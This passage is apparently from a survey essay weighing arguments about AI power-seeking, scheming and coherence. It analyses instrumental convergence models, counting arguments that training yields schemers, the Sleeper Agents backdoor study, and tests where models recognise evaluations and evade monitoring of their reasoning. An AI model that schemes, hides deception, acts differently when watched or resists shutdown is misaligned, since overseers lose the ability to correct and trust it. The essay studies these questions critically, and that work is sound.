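He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

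Under his first definition, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and water. Agents that like water best go to the second café, and the rest are indifferent between the cafés and pick at random. If each drink is the sole favorite of a third of the agents, the second café gets 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of them. The general proof similarly shows that extra lotteries never lower the best available expected utility, and that for any new lottery, some range of utility functions ranks it above all the old ones. Power as inclusion is therefore strictly but not absolutely convergent, because some agents gain nothing from the extra lotteries.

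*Interiority* requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one machine gives tea, coffee or water with probability 1/3 each, and a second machine also lets the agent move 0.01 of probability from any drink to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three drinks can use this to make a drink it prefers more likely, so it chooses the second machine. This argument proves that power as interiority is absolutely convergent. But the advantage can be small. An agent that wants only tea raises its chance of getting it from 0.333 to 0.343, so to use the second machine instead of the first, it would accept at most about a 2.9 percent risk of getting neither machine and being given water.

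Both definitions require the same outcomes to be available from both positions. *Permuted inclusion* drops this requirement. One position has more power if its set contains the other's after some renaming of the outcomes. Tarsney shows with a small example that this version is only weakly convergent:

| Choice | Probability of outcome 1 | Probability of outcome 2 | Probability of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
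| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If the agent goes down, it can choose either of the last two lotteries. Swapping the names of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the "up" lottery into the first "down" lottery, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The second "down" lottery only helps agents that would go down anyway, so by symmetry the two choices are equally likely.

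The symmetry also implies weak convergence, since a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a renamed copy of it, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. If the larger set extends beyond the copy in every direction, agents that were indifferent or nearly so will prefer the larger set. Tarsney proves that this fourth version, *permuted interiority*, is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

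### Positions that no definition can rank

Many pairs of positions have no ranking under any of these definitions, and Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair and still predict what a random agent tends to choose. His proof uses two kinds of control. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the others equally likely. A boost lets the agent make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. For three outcomes, the veto gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the boost gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

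An easy-to-please agent, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other two, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 0.8 from the boost. A hard-to-please agent, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other two, gets 0.5 from the veto and 0.6 from the boost. If nearly all agents are easy to please, a random agent will probably choose the veto, and if nearly all are hard to please, it will probably choose the boost. Tarsney's conditions allow both distributions, so they don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

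A numerical measure of power doesn't avoid this. Tarsney considers a measure that takes the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. By this measure the veto scores 0.69 and the boost 0.65, but the hard-to-please agent still chooses the boost.

The problem shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no expected utility maximizer prefers another position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries cause only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than for systems that face many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off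 other options.

Tarsney's conclusion still depends on what the agent can expect if it doesn't seek absolute power. Suppose that a successful bid for absolute power gives the agent its favorite outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid gives it the worst, worth 0. The hard-to-please agent with the boost makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 60 percent. The easy-to-please agent with the veto never does, because it already expects 1. Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to make a bid that involves a sacrifice and has a limited chance of success.

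### Is the thesis true by definition?

If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then power is obviously useful. Gallow objects that this makes the claim trivial, since cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and it doesn't follow that superintelligent machines will collect them. Some defenders reply that gaining power will cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so these defenders are assuming something about what the superintelligence wants.

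Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary but denies that they are trivial. His definitions of power don't refer to the agent's own ends. The results also imply that an agent may take risks to gain power, and they cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent can ignore free information, so learning something never removes a lottery. Money or energy can improve its chances of achieving almost any goal. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same one by doing nothing. This last step is an idealization that doesn't fit an agent that cares about the difference between being destroyed and being idle.

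The objection still has some force against inclusion. Free candles add lotteries and remove none, so they count as power under inclusion. If the candles cost anything, the agent loses a lottery in which it keeps the money, and inclusion no longer ranks the two positions. In effect, an agent can gain power under this definition only if it gives nothing up. Interiority excludes the candles because they don't help with every goal, but Tarsney admits that real choices rarely if ever meet either condition. He defends both as idealizations, like the assumption of free information in economics. Permuted inclusion is clearly not trivial, because in the three-lottery example the position with more power is no more popular than the other.

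*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a similar problem about the other half of the thesis. It argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit.

### The same choice in three models

In Turner's hub example, an agent chooses between shutdown and a hub leading to A, B or C. If all results are certain and the four final outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favorite, with no ties, the agent goes to the hub three times out of four in Turner's, Gallow's and Tarsney's models. So this part of the informal claim holds in all three models: an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose a position from which it can reach more of the outcomes it might want.

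The models disagree if the hub has three buttons that all lead to A. Turner's and Tarsney's agents care only about where they end up, so they are as likely to go to the hub as not. Gallow's Sia may also care which button it presses. If its desires for the three ways of reaching A are independent, it still goes to the hub three times out of four. The bias Gallow finds is therefore toward having more choices, even if they give the agent no more control over anything else. This helps explain why he doesn't call it a bias toward power.

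Tarsney acknowledges that agents might care about their own actions, including seeking power. No action would then be absolutely convergent, since any agent might strongly dislike it. He suspects that the weaker forms of convergence would survive, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. The café example supports this in one case, where an agent values tea in one café independently of tea in the other. There are then five possible favorites, three of them in the café with the longer menu, so that café's share falls from 2/3 to 3/5 but stays above half.

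The models differ further when outcomes are uncertain. If the hub delivers the agent's pick only 90 percent of the time, Turner's count can favor either the hub or shutdown. In Gallow's model, where Sia's desires are normally distributed, Sia still prefers the hub 74 percent of the time if it cares about both what it picks and what it gets. None of Tarsney's definitions ranks the two positions, because shutdown makes one outcome certain, which the hub can't do.

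No version of these models shows that an agent would take power from people. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for future work. Thorstad reads Gallow's results as showing that problematic power-seeking doesn't follow without more substantive assumptions about the agents. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the question as open and suggest adding assumptions about the environment. They argue that a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems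 and frustrated most of their goals.

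## Scheming: an argument that counts possible AI systems

Turner's theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, and anyone can check the count. The argument that training will probably produce a scheming AI system also relies on a count, but its defenders rarely define what they are counting. A schemer behaves well in training or testing so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting schemers and put the probability that training would produce one at about 25 percent. His estimate assumes that developers use ordinary methods to train a goal-directed system on long real-world tasks, and that the system is somewhat more capable than humans and understands that it is in training.

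### The argument

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to improve its score. Suppose they reward a system for collecting gold coins. Several fairly specific goals could lead the system to do well. It might value gold coins, something that closely tracks them in training, or the reward itself.

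But a system that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time could also do well. If it realizes that poor performance would lead to changes in its goal, it has a reason to collect coins until it is free to make paperclips. A system that wants staples or happiness has the same reason. More goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than in any other way. Other things being equal, training should then produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a broader argument of the same form, that a superintelligent system will probably want to kill people because few of its possible goals are compatible with human survival.

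The argument for schemers assumes that scheming would protect the system's goal, which Carlsmith doubts. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. He might end up obsessed with bricks. Training keeps adjusting a schemer in the same way. A schemer whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is staples behave alike in training, so nothing in their scores would lead gradient descent to keep one from turning into the other.

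The word "more" is also unclear. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure, which is a rule for what share of the space each set of goals takes up. He uses "count" as a loose stand-in for a measure.

### The same reasoning applied to addition

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay from the AI Optimists blog. They argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize to cases outside their training data. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits only has to match the training data and can give any answers elsewhere. There are "more" ways to overfit, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that overfits.

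Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The network trains on 992 problems, so a function can give any of these sums for the other 99,999,008 pairs and still fit the training data perfectly.

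Only one of the functions that fit is correct everywhere. A function picked at random from them has a 1 in 19,999 chance of solving each new problem, so on average it solves about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million. Fewer than one in 10 to the power of 184 million of these functions solve more than half. Yet trained networks learn to solve addition problems they have never seen.

Networks can represent the bad functions, as shown by an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new cases, and the resulting networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new cases. Their parameters were usually close to those of normally trained networks, one of which got 98.5 percent of new cases right on a task where guessing gets 50 percent. Bad networks are therefore easy to find close to normally trained ones,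 but normal training avoids them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event gets a 50 percent chance.

### Functions, parameters or programs

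Making the scheming argument precise requires choosing what to count. The addition example counts functions, so two networks that always give the same answers count as one. The alternatives are to count parameter settings or programs, and the choice can reverse the result.

A tiny network that multiplies its input by two parameters, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, can compute three functions: return the input, return the input with its sign flipped, or always return 0. If we count functions, each has a share of 1/3. But there are nine parameter settings, and five of them always return 0, because a single 0 is enough. If we count settings, "always return 0" has a share of 5/9 and the other two functions have 2/9 each.

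Suppose each program is a string of 20 bits (0s and 1s) and there are two ways to fit some training data. The first uses 5 bits to state a general rule and ignores the other 15. The second uses 12 bits to memorize the data and takes its answers to new cases from the other 8. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that memorize and one that follows the rule, so counting functions favors memorizing by 256 to 1. But 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings follow the rule and only 256 memorize, so counting strings favors the rule by 128 to 1. Counting strings gives more weight to simpler programs because they need fewer bits and leave more free to vary.

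A count of programs can therefore predict that networks generalize. Whether it also predicts schemers is a separate question.

### Hubinger's version and Turner's reply

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had made a counting argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* ("deceptive alignment" is another name for scheming). In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, he agreed that counting functions doesn't work but said he had never done so. He then gave a simple model of a count that he considered valid.

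In the model, all systems have the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to search for plans, and differ only in the bits that specify their goal. An aligned goal takes *a* bits. A scheming goal takes *l* bits to make it long-term and *b* more to specify what it is. Hubinger assumes *a* is less than *l* + *b*, so the simplest aligned goal is simpler than the simplest scheming goal. He also assumes *l* is less than *a*.

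Let *a* = 10, *l* = 6 and *b* = 8. A complete scheming goal takes 14 bits, compared with 10 for an aligned one, but its last 8 bits can have any values because in this model any long-term goal leads to scheming. A random string therefore gives an aligned goal with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a scheming goal with probability 1/2⁶, or 1 in 64, so schemers are 16 times as common as aligned systems. If *l* is 13 instead, the probability of a scheming goal falls to 1 in 8,192, and aligned systems are 8 times as common as schemers.

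So the result depends on whether *l* is less than *a*. Hubinger assumes it is, but concedes that others could contest this. The result also depends on there being only one goal that performs well without scheming. A commenter pointed out that many goals might track reward closely enough to perform well without scheming. In the example, sixteen such goals of 10 bits each would make the two sides equal. Hubinger agreed with the commenter, and said that more complex assumptions make it harder to model the situation in concrete mathematical terms.

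He compared the formalism to a proof-checker, which catches mistakes in reasoning from assumptions but can't check whether the assumptions are true. By that standard his model succeeds. It shows that someone can consistently expect networks both to generalize and to scheme, so the failure of the addition argument doesn't refute every counting argument. But the model gives no reason to think that *l* is less than *a* in a real network. Belrose also objected that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and structure are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths.

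Hubinger said that his arguments had always been about parameter settings or something like them. Turner didn't believe this. Hubinger had said in the talk that essentially only one model fully shares its designers' goals, and Turner pointed out that many parameter settings would produce that same model. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea at a high level.

Turner developed his objection in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). If the argument counts parameter settings, nobody understands them well enough to do the count, as Hubinger accepted. If it counts programs, Turner considers it even weaker than counting functions, since functions at least relate to neural networks. He included his own two papers on power-seeking among the "irrelevant counting arguments".

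Turner notes some evidence that the share of parameter settings that compute a function is a good guide to how likely training is to find that function. If so, parameter settings are the right thing to count, but he is right that nobody has done this count, and no one knows what share of them would produce a schemer.

### Carlsmith's weaker argument

Carlsmith doesn't think the number of goals gives a probability directly either. He compares that inference to arguing that nobody could build a working car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The inference ignores how strongly training selects among goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal that performs well, and each step of gradient descent can rule out at least half of the remaining goals. A hundred steps could then overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may involve more than a million steps.

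Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the extra steps help only if training favors non-schemers. He thinks it might, because a schemer has to work out how its long-term goal bears on each task and look for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning could lower its score.

He does find one version persuasive, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 percent if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50 percent if each cuisine is. Since Bob may prefer Mexican food, 91 percent is too confident, but the number of restaurants still seems to matter somewhat.

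Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument would have supported overfitting just as well, and they note that many machine-learning researchers once found the argument for overfitting convincing. Carlsmith asks what they would use in place of indifference. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it is natural to suspect them all equally, and a critic of indifference has to explain why that is reasonable when counting schemers is not. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't establish how likely scheming is, so Carlsmith's 25 percent remains a personal judgment. The hazy argument is still a reason to investigate scheming.

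### What the addition example leaves open

The addition example refutes the inference from "most functions that fit the training data have this property" to "training will probably produce a network with this property", but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. An overfitting network fails on new problems, whereas a capable schemer gets them right because performing well is part of its plan. Success on new problems therefore doesn't distinguish a schemer from an honest system. Hubinger even considers the tendency to learn simple patterns a reason for concern, because deception might be a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data.

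Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. A figure that low requires evidence that training selects against schemers, and they offer some briefly. They argue that networks tend to learn functions in which small changes in input produce small changes in output, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. They also doubt that a trained network stores its goal separately from the abilities it uses to pursue that goal, as Hubinger's model assumes. These arguments are worth testing on real networks, but the addition example doesn't support them.

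Turner argues more narrowly that counting gives almost no evidence that a system will become a schemer if developers train it to predict text and then lightly adjust it with human feedback. He sets aside systems deliberately trained to act autonomously, which the leading companies now build. Carlsmith's estimate is for goal-directed systems trained on long tasks, so the two are partly discussing different systems.

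### Evidence from trained systems

Hubinger had already come to prefer experiments to theory on this question. In the *Sleeper Agents* project, he and his colleagues trained models to deceive and found that later safety training didn't remove the deception from large models. Turner objected that the researchers had trained the deception in on purpose, so the result gave little evidence about deception that a model develops in pursuit of some other goal.

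In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of leading models, according to brainai-pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Training models to reason about written safety principles before acting reduced covert actions about 30-fold in some models. But a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often recognizes tests, and the news outlet Transformer reported in September 2026 that Apollo considered its own results of limited use for that reason. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions but can evade monitoring of its written reasoning when testers tell it to.

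## Expected utility: whether coherence theorems say what the argument needs

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that an advanced AI system will maximize expected utility, although nobody has to build one that way. The usual reason for expecting it is the coherence argument, according to which a capable agent that did anything else would waste things it cares about.

### The argument

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the waste with an example from Omohundro. An agent prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If it starts in San Jose, it takes a taxi to San Francisco, another to Oakland and a third back to San Jose, paying three fares to end up where it began. The same preferences would then lead it to repeat the trip. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that an available alternative (staying in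 San Jose) is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set out the general argument like this:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
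3. So the choices of such agents will maximize the expected value of some utility function.

The conclusion concerns only what the agent chooses, so the agent need not calculate any utilities. Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Writers who accept the argument usually infer that advanced systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

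### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem that people cite most often comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. The agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
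- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

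Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing. Let coffee have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. To find the utility of tea, we can offer the agent a choice between tea and a ticket that gives coffee with probability p and nothing otherwise. The axioms imply that there is exactly one p at which the agent is indifferent. If it is 0.6, tea has a utility of 0.6. By the independence axiom, this ticket can then replace tea in any other lottery. A coin flip between coffee and tea is therefore as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of coffee, so the agent prefers the coin flip to a 0.7 chance of coffee.

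If an agent violates an axiom, this theorem implies only that no utility function describes its choices. The theorem doesn't mention trades, losses or exploitation. Showing that the agent would pursue a dominated strategy requires a separate argument for each axiom, called a money pump, which describes a series of trades that would leave the violator worse off. The taxi rides are a money pump for one kind of violation of transitivity. Money pumps depend on assumptions about how the agent deals with a series of choices, and Thornley argues that one of these assumptions is doubtful.

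He finds the same problem with the other theorems people cite. Dutch book theorems show that certain agents will accept bets that add up to a sure loss, but they constrain the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does involve domination, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

### Why completeness is the weak point

Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent offered two things has to do something. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and we can distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it holds $11. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls the second attitude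 a preferential gap. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, describes incomplete preferences as ubiquitous in ordinary life.

No utility function can describe a gap like this. If having no preference meant equal utility, the egg and the egg plus a dollar would both have the same utility as the album, and therefore the same utility as each other. But the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

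Completeness matters for the other axioms too. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the most careful defense of the axioms, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity.

### A trade that loses a dollar

Let A be the egg, A-minus the same egg with a $1 fee, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and doesn't rank either against B. It starts with A and knows that a trader will offer two swaps.

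The trader first offers B for A. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it has the egg but has lost a dollar it could have kept. An agent that flips a coin at each step ends up with A-minus one time in four.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album.

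The rule never conflicts with the preferences of an agent that knows its future options, reasons backward from them and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between C and D. It prefers C to D, but the rule forbids C because C is worse than A. By transitivity, D is also worse than A, so everything the agent could get by giving up A was worse than A. The agent would have foreseen this and kept A, so it would never face this choice.

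### What the rule costs

An agent that follows the rule has to remember its past, because its choices depend on it. Two agents may both own the album, but only the one that used to own the egg has to refuse A-minus. Gustafsson rules out this dependence on the past by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Thornley replies that the coherence argument depends instead on a prediction that advanced agents will in fact ignore their past options, and he sees no reason to expect that of an agent that benefits from remembering them.

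Thornley's original wording also failed when a gamble turned out badly. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a ticket with an even chance of paying $100. The ticket loses, and someone offers the agent $9 for it. The rule forbids the deal because $9 is worse than the $10 the agent turned down. After a commenter raised such a case, Thornley limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

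The rule's need for foresight is a larger drawback. If the agent takes B and then unexpectedly has to give it up for either A-minus or something worse, the rule forbids both. Thornley answers that an agent with complete preferences can also end up worse off through surprise, so the agent's limited knowledge is to blame. This fairly defends incomplete preferences, but he later wrote that he had become less convinced that advanced agents would know their trades in advance. He allowed that without this assumption there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

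The last drawback directly affects the argument, because once the agent has given up A for B, it behaves as if it preferred B to A-minus. One commenter argued that after enough choices, an outside observer would see an agent with complete preferences. Thornley conceded that a wide enough variety of past decisions would have this effect, though the agent might take a very long time to make them or never do so.

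### Does the rule complete the preferences after all?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen worked out a more general rule for an agent that compares whole plans. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and among the rest it avoids any that is worse than a plan that was available earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the results of its choices.

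He then asks how far repeated choices would fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences, an effect he calls "trammelling". When the agent knows which choices might come, he argues that no trammelling occurs, because the agent picked its plan at the start from several that it found equally acceptable. When choices arise that the agent had never considered, he proves that trammelling is limited. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, such as eggs and albums, and the agent can rank options within a class but never across classes. Then at least one option from each class always remains in a set from which the agent chooses arbitrarily. The agent may learn to ignore inferior eggs and albums, but it never has to rank the best egg against the best album.

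John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* that this moves the problem to the beginning. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that picks the album over the egg with a dollar today may pick the egg with a dollar when someone offers the same choice again.

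Both points are right, but they concern different questions. Petersen's theorems refute the first premise of the coherence argument, because his agent has no utility function and never pursues a dominated strategy. But its behavior in any one run may look just like utility maximization. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* suggested describing an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences as one that picks a utility function at random and then acts on it. Thornley agreed that this roughly matches a known theorem.

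Under that description, incomplete preferences also offer only limited reassurance. An agent of this kind prefers one option to another when all its possible utility functions agree. If more money would help it get a better egg and a better album, it wants more money, however wide the gap in its preferences between eggs and albums. A gap makes an agent safer only if it lies between the right options, and Thornley has proposed placing one so that an agent accepts shutdown.

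### The dispute over the title

Several readers disliked the title of Thornley's post. One, Habryka, compared it to denying that there are voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Others preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem is any result of the form "an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behavior has a certain kind of consistency". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would probably meet that definition.

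Thornley answered that people can use the name however they like, but that the first premise is still false. He is right that the definition can't make the argument sound. Habryka also doubted that anyone believed every advanced AI system would be a perfect maximizer. Thornley said he was disputing a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

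### Other ways to defend completeness

Wentworth and David Lorell tried a different defense in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Their committee consists of John and David, who have to share a pizza:

| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
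| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they agree beforehand to give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David.

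Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a committee has a reason to complete its preferences by contract. In harder cases, the contract has to be random, making pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely while keeping the overall chance of anchovy the same. They present this argument as intuitive, not rigorous.

It succeeds against an agent that refuses every swap it doesn't strictly prefer, which Petersen's agent doesn't do. In the example, the committee can accept or refuse each of two offers, so it has four plans. Refusing both gives John 1.5 and David 2, which is worse for both than accepting both. Accepting only anchovy gives them 1 and 3, and accepting only pepperoni gives them 2.5 and 1.5. No plan is better for both people than either of these, or than accepting both. An agent that compares whole plans therefore has to rule out refusing both offers but can pick any of the other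 three plans, so it avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

Philosophers have also argued for completeness without appealing to exploitation. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) considers the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, he develops a theory of choice for people with incomplete preferences, but asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires complete ones.

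Another conflict arises when a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right, plus a dollar, which seems a reason to prefer it. But however the coin landed, the person choosing doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right one. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires preferring the left box. These puzzles show that incomplete preferences are hard to combine with other attractive principles, but they don't supply the prediction about machines' behavior that the coherence argument needs.

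### Whether advanced agents would avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), Bales rejects the argument at every step. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model behavior, though he doesn't argue for this. He thinks the argument fails most clearly at continuity.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will never risk C for a chance of A, however small the risk. Such an agent would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of C, and the same penny to remove a 0.01 percent risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a sure loss. Bales gives the example of an AI system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

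He also doubts that developers or competition would remove every exploitable pattern. Suppose three members of a company's board rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, like Omohundro's taxi passenger. Companies still use majority votes in highly competitive markets, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits outweigh it. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect an AI system from someone who lies to it or threatens it. Making its preferences fully consistent takes computing power and effort that could go into other abilities.

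Bales therefore finds a weaker claim more plausible, that development will push systems toward behaving like expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim doesn't depend on any theorem about all possible agents, and it leaves open how close the resemblance will be.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

We might learn very little from even a sound coherence argument. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent looks exploitable, but it may want a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got what it wanted. In general, a utility function that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does will fit any behavior. Knowing that an agent maximizes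 expected utility therefore doesn't let us predict anything until we specify what the utility depends on.

Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) considers a deterministic MDP in which the agent's reward depends only on the final outcome. Suppose a robot can move between three rooms at any time but always stays in the room where it starts. If staying in the first room is optimal, no other room can be better, and the same holds for the other two rooms. So the robot's policy is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

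The general proof uses pairs of final states where the policy sometimes ends up in the first and sometimes in the second when it could have reached either. An optimal policy can do this only if the two states have equal value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy maximizes only a utility function that gives them all the same value.

This answers the charge of triviality, since some behavior doesn't maximize any interesting utility function over final states. But it doesn't restore the first premise, because the theorem shows only that no such function fits the robot, not that the robot loses anything it cares about. A robot that doesn't rank the rooms against each other loses nothing by staying put. Thornley's rule also requires memory beyond the current state, which the model doesn't give the agent, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that uncertainty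 about the current state would break the proof. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to care only about final states.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes an expected utility maximizer that never breaks the law. The example starts with a trading system that pursues only profit. A second system gets a utility of 1 for copying the first system's next trade if that trade is legal, and a utility of 1 for making no trade if it isn't. The post argues that people should instead debate which kinds of system are easier to train and more competitive. It concedes that systems that pursue only results have an advantage in training, because a trading firm can measure profit every day, while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

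## Shutdown: utility indifference and the theorems that followed

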